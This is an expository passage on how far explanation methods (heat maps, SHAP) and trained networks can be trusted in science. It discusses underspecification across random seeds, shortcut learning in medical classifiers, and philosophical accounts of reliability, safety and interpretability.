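The simplest heat maps, also called saliency maps, colour each pixel according to how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

A slope describes only very small changes. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if it detects either of two warning signs:

score = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

If both signs are fully present, x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Reducing either one slightly leaves the score at 1, so both slopes are zero. A heat map of these slopes would highlight neither sign, although the score would fall to 0 if both were absent.

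*Shapley values* instead measure what happens when whole features are added or removed. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group among its members, and SHAP applies them to models. Imagine a skin classifier whose score depends on whether the lesion is dark and whether the photograph is pink:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Dark lesion | 0.50 |
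| Pink tint | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

For a photograph with both features, we add them one at a time, in each possible order. If darkness comes first, it adds 0.40 and the tint then adds 0.30. If the tint comes first, it adds 0.10 and darkness then adds 0.60. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

- Dark lesion: (0.40 + 0.60)/2 = 0.50
- Pink tint: (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20

The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the score for this photograph and the score with neither feature. In the earlier example, each warning sign would get a value of one half, so Shapley values avoid the blank heat map.

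They also depend on what "removing" a feature means. The calculation above compares the photograph with one that has a pale lesion and no tint. If the comparison photograph were already pink, the tint would get a value of 0 and darkness would get 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Neither answer is wrong, but a doctor who sees only the numbers may not know which comparison produced them. The computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and an image has thousands of pixels, so software usually approximates the values.

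### Explanations that barely change

A heat map that highlights a tumour may not reflect what the network learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on learning by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heat map should change completely. Maps based on simple gradients did change, but those from a method called guided backpropagation still clearly showed the outline of the object after the researchers had randomised many of the layers. An edge detector, which needs no training, can produce a similar picture.

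The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which left no real connection between image and label to learn. Some methods again produced much the same heat maps as they did for properly trained networks. People who judge heat maps by eye may therefore prefer those that are least informative about the network.

Shapley values have a different limitation, which Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024. Their theorems cover methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, as the 0.50 and 0.20 did above. Linear roughly means that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, the method treats each contribution separately. SHAP and integrated gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

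Suppose two classifiers use only a lesion's darkness to give it a score from 0 to 1. Both give a score of 0.1 at the baseline, where darkness is 0, and 0.5 to a patient whose lesion has a darkness of 0.6. By completeness, the value of darkness must be 0.4 for both. But the first classifier's score might rise steadily with darkness, while the second's might reach 0.9 at a darkness of 0.4 and then fall. Making the patient's lesion slightly darker would then raise the first score and lower the second, so we cannot tell from the value of 0.4 whether a darker lesion would score higher or lower.

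Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, using such values to answer questions like this can be no better than guessing. The values still divide up the output correctly, but users often read them as answers to questions they were not designed to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it, much as the auditors of the skin classifiers did when they shifted the colours of the photographs.

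### Two tests of consistency

Researchers usually don't have the correct explanation of a network to check other explanations against. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose checking explanations for consistency instead.

Any single explanation method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. The method that kept producing the same outlines from randomised networks fails this requirement, because a trained network and a random one are very different models. Several kinds of heat map also fail it. When researchers shifted all the values in an image by a constant and adjusted the network to compensate, the predictions stayed exactly the same but these heat maps changed. Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph in which the heat maps for "husky" and "flute" highlight almost the same areas.

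The other requirement is that different methods with the same purpose agree about a given case, but not when they are applied to clearly different cases. SHAP often fails this test when compared with LIME, which fits a simple formula to a network's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which the two rarely agreed.

Schuster and Boge put the test of each individual method first, because several unreliable methods may agree by chance. Their approach is a form of robustness analysis, which cosmologists use to compare simulations, and it has the same weakness because methods that share a mistake can pass both tests. They accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. They present no experiments, so it is unclear how often explanations that pass are right.

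It can also be difficult to decide which models are similar. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing outputs is usually enough, but that researchers may sometimes need to consider the architecture as well. The networks that learned modular addition may be such a case. Some gave the same answers but seemed to use different methods, so faithful explanations of them would have to differ. The tests are therefore better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones.

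### The patient who settles the question

Oh and Jin argue that even an explanation that passes every such test may reveal nothing about how the phenomenon works. They use chest X-rays to show why further testing may not help.

The markers on the COVID-19 images were a relatively easy problem, because the shortcut stopped working at new hospitals. The heat maps had correctly highlighted the markers, but they highlighted the lungs in the same way. People could tell which was the shortcut only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

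A shortcut that works everywhere is harder to find. Oh and Jin suggest that patient positioning during X-rays may be one, since it was related to the diagnosis in both datasets in the COVID-19 study. If sick patients were always positioned one way and healthy patients another in every hospital researchers could test, a network that detects the disease and one that detects the position would give identical answers. Adding more hospitals would not distinguish the two networks unless the pattern broke in one of those hospitals.

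A single image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show whether the classifier relies on signs of disease or on position, but ordinary data contains no such image. Researchers would have to create one by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the position, or find a ward that positions all patients the same way. Both approaches require knowledge that is not in the network, such as what the disease looks like or how the ward works.

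Even with every shortcut removed, a network might not work the way the real process does. Two networks could give the right answer for every possible input, one by steps that match the real process and the other by completely different steps. A faithful explanation of each would describe that network equally well. A scientist who happened to have the first would believe something true about the phenomenon, but only by luck, because the evidence would have looked just as good with the second.

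Researchers can restrict a network's architecture so that it must follow known causal steps. But Oh and Jin argue that the designers then supply the structure themselves, as Lemos and colleagues did for the solar system. The restriction also leaves the details of each step unexplained.

Researchers can treat a network's explanations as hypotheses and look for evidence outside the network. In 2023, Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues trained a network to identify sex from retinal photographs. From heat maps of its decisions, they identified 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. They measured these differences in a separate set of images and found that nine were statistically significant. They then tested those nine on another new set and confirmed five, including a greater total length of blood vessels in men. Ophthalmologists who had done no better than chance at telling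 the sexes apart improved considerably after learning about these features.

The study did not establish that the network relied on the five features, or explain why men's and women's eyes differ in them. But the evidence for these differences comes from measurements of the eyes, so it would remain valid even if the heat maps had misrepresented the network.

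## Networks with the same data and score that behave differently

A medical classifier may fail at a new hospital because a misleading cue in the training data improved its score. It may also fail because several models fitted the data equally well, and chance during training determined which one the hospital got. This second problem can occur even in a model with only two adjustable numbers.

### Two epidemics with the same early growth

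A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have it now (I) and those who have recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease when everyone else can still catch it, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. Early in an epidemic, S/N is close to 1, so the second equation becomes

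dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − γ. Early case counts reveal this difference but neither rate on its own, so they cannot distinguish between these two epidemics:

| | First epidemic | Second epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate β, per day | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Recovery rate γ, per day | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average time a person is infectious | 3.3 days | 10 days |
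| Largest share of people infected at once | 9% | 30% |
| Share of people ever infected | 68% | 94% |

The last row comes from solving z = 1 − e^(−βz/γ), where z is the share of people who ever catch the disease. Cases double about every three and a half days at first in both epidemics, but the second would overwhelm a health service prepared for the first.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used gradient descent to fit an epidemic model to early cases simulated from the model's own equations. The model was therefore exactly right, but its forecast still depended on the program's initial guess for how long people stay infectious. Two forecasts that matched the early cases equally well had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

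An epidemiologist can find this gap without running the program, because β and γ appear in the early equation only as β − γ. The equations also show which measurement would close it. If doctors find that patients stay infectious for ten days, γ is 0.1 and the second forecast is right. Waiting for more cases is a slower way to tell the forecasts apart. When a tenth of the population has caught the disease, the two growth rates are 0.15 and 0.17 per day, a difference that incomplete reporting could easily hide.

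D'Amour and colleagues found a similar gap in a model fitted to real data, a linear score that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. People often inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so a score can use any one variant from such a cluster with almost the same result. The researchers built 1,000 versions of the score that used different variants from each cluster. All were about equally accurate for British people, but their accuracy varied much more for people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two populations was only 0.135, so choosing the best version for British people would hardly have helped the others.

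D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data. The two staircase-lamp networks are a small example, because they agree on all four switch positions but not on sliders set halfway. The researchers distinguish this from failures in which a misleading cue improves the score, as the hospital's identity did for the pneumonia networks. Using that cue lowers the loss for any network trained on those X-rays, so retraining would probably reproduce the fault. With an underspecified procedure, retraining may produce a different fault or none.

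### Fifty runs of the same training program

Cosmologists and meteorologists exposed weaknesses in their networks by changing a simulation's rules or withholding strong storms from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues changed only the random seed. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then tested all 50 networks on photographs from outside the training set, first as they were and then with various kinds of damage:

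| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

All the networks did worse on damaged photographs, an ordinary effect of distribution shift, but on pixelated photographs they also differed from one another more than 20 times as much as on undamaged ones. A network's score on undamaged photographs did not reliably predict its score on damaged ones. More training data did not remove these differences. A larger network that had first learned from about 300 million images reached a higher accuracy of 86.2 per cent on undamaged photographs, but the accuracy of 30 versions of it still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

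The team then studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Doctors diagnose this condition with a blood test. Most patients have the test in the morning, but those who need closer monitoring also have it at other times. A network could therefore use the timing of a test to infer how worried the doctors were, which might not work in a hospital with different routines.

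D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks on the records of 703,782 American patients, using five random seeds for each of three designs. On a scale from 0 to 100, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6. The researchers then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, which lowered the scores and spread them out. Two networks that differed only in their seeds each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

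When the researchers removed the time of day from the inputs and retrained, the new network did just as well on the ordinary test. Finding that a procedure is underspecified is useful because a sensible restriction may remove the fault without reducing accuracy. Someone still has to think of the restriction, and D'Amour and colleagues found that success on one such *stress test* was often a poor predictor of success on another.

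Language models can differ even more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

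The networks had apparently learned different methods. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful versions used the grammar of the sentences, while the others did something closer to comparing lists of words. Most of the sentence pairs in the standard test evidently did not require grammar.

### How much of the variation is luck

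One network may score higher than another just because a few borderline examples in the test happen to suit it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this kind of luck from real differences, using two sizes of BERT trained 1,000 times each on a small language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples, so most of its variation was luck. For the larger model, the standard deviation hardly fell, from 2.24 to 2.08, which means that most of the variation came from real differences between the trained networks.

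D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a network that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. Accuracy varied more between the networks on some skin types than it did overall, but chance could explain most of this. Only one of the four skin types tested showed fairly convincing signs of a real difference between the networks, so this is much weaker evidence than the results for pixelated photographs.

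The seed's effect also depends on what researchers measure. In 2021, David Picard trained ResNet-50 with 50 seeds and found that the best and worst accuracies on ImageNet differed by half a percentage point. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether a mathematical proof can guarantee that small changes to an input will not change a network's answer. The gap on that measure was 83 per cent with only ten seeds.

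*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds assign to each next word. The models first became more alike and then moved apart. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words and function words such as "of" than on rare words and words that carry most of the content. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to their seed in this respect, though the larger BERT shows that size does not always help.

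Some failures hardly depend on the seed. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) predicted how networks that model physical systems would get the distribution of a physical quantity wrong, and the predictions held for all three seeds tested. A failure this consistent probably comes from the data or the design.

These differences complicate claims that one model is better than another. An earlier study estimated that 86 per cent of papers on classifying medical images had more than a 5 per cent chance of making such a claim falsely. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to the calculation, so researchers need more evidence. Safety tests require the same caution. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained five copies of each language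 model on the same extra data. In some cases, the measured harmfulness of the answers varied substantially, partly because the models also chose their words with some randomness.

### What an error estimate assumes

Scorzato (2024) argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that statistics alone cannot establish how reliable a network is. Infinitely many models can fit the same data yet make different predictions about the next case, so estimating a model's error requires assumptions that the data do not supply. A test score of 76 per cent, for example, predicts future accuracy only if future images resemble the test images.

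More elaborate methods also depend on assumptions. Bayesian statistics can compare the probabilities of different weights, but someone must first choose a class of models and assign starting probabilities. A large data set can make those starting probabilities unimportant, but it may not do so when a model has as many parameters as data points. Researchers sometimes train a second network to flag inputs on which the first may be wrong, but they then have to rely on the second network as well.

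Physicists have the same problem in principle. Newton's laws passed every test for two centuries before anyone found that they do not always hold. Scorzato thinks the difference is that networks rest on more assumptions, and more complex ones. Van der Waals could list his assumptions and examine them one by one. A network's list would be just as short if researchers knew a few rules that guaranteed the same result from any starting weights. No one has found such rules, so Scorzato concludes that the list has to include the starting weights and perhaps the training data. Stein and Raidl cite evidence that even the method for drawing the starting weights matters, since changing it altered one kind of network's test error by up to 12 per cent.

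In Scorzato's view, this complexity makes reliability harder to assess in two ways. Scientists usually agree on which rival models to compare with a traditional one, but a network with billions of weights has no obvious list of rivals. Scientists can also state a traditional model's limits in measurable terms, such as a range of temperatures. A network learns its own features from the data, so its users may not know which measurements would show that a new case is outside its range.

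Scorzato calls a model interpretable if people can grasp its assumptions, even if they do not follow every step of its calculations. Without that understanding, they cannot plausibly estimate its reliability.

The experiments with seeds support this argument only for some questions. The seed hardly matters for predicting ResNet-50's average accuracy on ordinary photographs, because all 50 networks scored almost the same. Predicting its accuracy on pixelated photographs requires knowing the seed, or at least how much the results vary. Scorzato accepts that simple rules are enough if they guarantee a stable range of results.

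The epidemic model also shows that having few assumptions does not make a forecast reliable. It had only two rates, yet it gave very different forecasts from the same data. But its simplicity let an epidemiologist see what was missing.

### Trust without transparency

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends computational reliabilism, which allows people to trust a computation they cannot inspect. The paper is about simulations rather than neural networks, and it builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable way of forming beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine usually makes good coffee, a good cup today is a reason to expect one tomorrow, even if the drinker does not know how the machine works.

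Durán and Formanek count validation tests, past successes, expert knowledge, robustness analysis and *verification* as evidence of reliability. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. They consider expert knowledge weak evidence by itself, and consider verification and validation stronger. They also require scientists to have reasons for trusting the checks. Those reasons may depend on further checks, and Durán and Formanek leave open where this series of checks ends.

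Their example of robustness is a pair of epidemic simulations for Italy by Marco Ajelli and colleagues. One followed individual people, and the other followed whole local populations linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak, but the second predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more people would catch the disease, which the researchers traced to its assumption that people within each population mix evenly.

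Durán and Formanek think much of their account applies to other uses of computers, provided that suitable checks exist, but some of these checks are weaker for neural networks. Programmers can verify that the training code works, but they can't check an ordinary network against its equations for the phenomenon, because it contains none. Retraining with a new seed is also a much milder test than comparing two differently built simulations. If networks fail even this milder test, as they did on pixelated photographs, their agreement on the standard test gives little reason to trust them on such images.

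A network's good record also applies only to the particular set of weights that was tested. On average, two of the 50 ResNets disagreed on 16 per cent of the undamaged photographs, although each classified about 76 per cent correctly. Reliabilists can accept that at least one network was wrong in each disagreement, because they do not require a reliable process to be right every time. But a hospital that replaces its network with a retrained one cannot assume that the new network will be right about the same patients.

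### The right answer by luck

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that trusting a network requires knowledge, in the sense that its answer must be correct and must not be one that could easily have been wrong. Philosophers call the second condition *safety*. For example, someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief, and also a good reason for it if they don't know that the clock has stopped. Most philosophers would still deny that this person knows what time it is.

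High accuracy does not guarantee safety. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 98 per cent of the time, but its answers don't depend on the patients' health. Vandenburgh's main example is a COVID-19 classifier that uses patients' positions as a shortcut, so a healthy patient in the same position as a sick one might have got the same diagnosis.

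Safety can also depend on where people use a network. Suppose a classifier recognises COVID-19 but mistakes SARS for it. In a hospital that almost never sees SARS, this hardly matters. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis of COVID-19 is unsafe, because the next patient with the same result could easily have SARS. Goldman, whose work inspired computational reliabilism, described a similar case in which a driver admires a real barn in an area full of fake ones. The driver sees as well as ever, but can't reliably recognise barns there.

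Vandenburgh's requirement is that a network handle only the changes that are likely to occur. We judge human eyesight in a similar way. A mule painted to look like a zebra can fool people too, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras.

A network may use irrelevant information and still give the right answers. Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, and a program has to report whether x is 1. It calculates x + 0.3xy and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The answer is always right, although y can change the result of the calculation. An explanation that highlights y would be a reason to investigate the program, but not proof of a fault.

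It is hard to decide which changes are likely, or close enough to the actual situation to count. Moving a patient a few centimetres is a small change in ordinary terms, but it changes many pixels. The choice of seed is also hard to classify. A hospital will not change the seed of a network it has already installed, so in one sense the network's answers could not easily have been different. But the hospital could not have used test scores to determine which seed would work best on unfamiliar images, so a correct answer on such an image still looks partly like luck.

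### Equal accuracy from different genes

*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) presents a method that searches for accurate networks that rely on different inputs. On METABRIC, a large breast cancer dataset, it found three networks whose important genes did not overlap at all with those from ten ordinary training runs. Each list of genes may correctly describe its own network, but a biologist who saw only one could easily mistake it for a finding about cancer.

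In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti argues that opacity causes serious problems for only a narrow set of scientific goals. One is explaining how a cancer develops, which requires biologists to match the parts of a model with genes and processes and understand how they interact. This is impossible with a large network. Opacity is less of a problem for sorting tumours into types, because biologists can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the network produced them.

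The METABRIC result fits this distinction, because networks that rely on different genes can be equally useful for prediction but cannot all identify the genes that drive the disease. "Narrow" may be an understatement, though, since Ratti also says that molecular biologists see explaining mechanisms as the goal of their discipline. He warns that networks can change a field's priorities, because scientists who adopt them may start to favour questions that they can answer well with networks.

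Underspecification also affects models that only sort or predict. The 50 ImageNet networks only classified images, and they still differed on damaged photographs. Ratti's argument holds for a classifier only while its users can keep checking its results.

### One eye clinic and two cameras

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a network that detects eye damage caused by diabetes, varying only some of the random starting weights. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the researchers kept a fifth type for testing. The ten versions varied more in accuracy on the fifth camera than on the standard test, by an amount that chance would rarely produce. The researchers looked closely at two versions whose predicted risks matched the true rates of disease about equally well on the four familiar cameras, and found that they behaved quite differently on the fifth.

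Suppose a clinic uses one of these versions with a familiar camera, on patients who resemble those in the test. Durán and Formanek's account supports relying on it if it has passed its validation tests and eye specialists find its results plausible. Ratti would also accept using it for screening, as long as the clinic can compare its results with specialists' diagnoses. A researcher who wanted to learn from it how diabetes damages the eye would be in a much worse position, even with the familiar camera.

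Vandenburgh would want to know whether many of the clinic's patients had another disease that looked similar in photographs. If they did, the network's correct diagnoses could be unsafe despite its good score. The clinic could check this by testing the network on patients with that disease and on photographs with slightly different lighting.

Scorzato's argument implies that the clinic should treat the test score as valid only under certain conditions, and state those conditions in terms it can measure, such as camera type and patient age. A specialist could also check every patient the network flags, which would catch false alarms but not the cases it misses. Scorzato thinks reliable error estimates are especially important when users need to know how much a system misses.

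Suppose the clinic buys the fifth type of camera. None of these positions supports relying on the old test score. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good record in one field may be unreliable in another, and the same reasoning applies to a new camera. Vandenburgh would not yet count even a correct diagnosis as knowledge, because errors might be common on photographs from that camera. Ratti's approach requires a new comparison with specialists' diagnoses.

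The clinic could begin by asking specialists to grade a few hundred photographs from the new camera. If the network were right on about 90 per cent of 287 photographs, the number D'Amour and colleagues had, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. A reliabilist could accept a good result as grounds for using the network with this camera. Scorzato's argument is a reason for more caution, because nobody knows which features of the photographs the network depends on, and a new lens or a change in lighting could make the result out of date.

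The result would also apply only to the version the clinic had tested. If the supplier retrained the network with a new seed, the clinic would have to repeat the test, even if the training data and the standard score stayed the same. In the meantime, the clinic could run all ten versions on each new photograph and send any they disagreed on to a specialist. Agreement would be less informative, because all ten versions learned from the same photographs and could make the same mistake.
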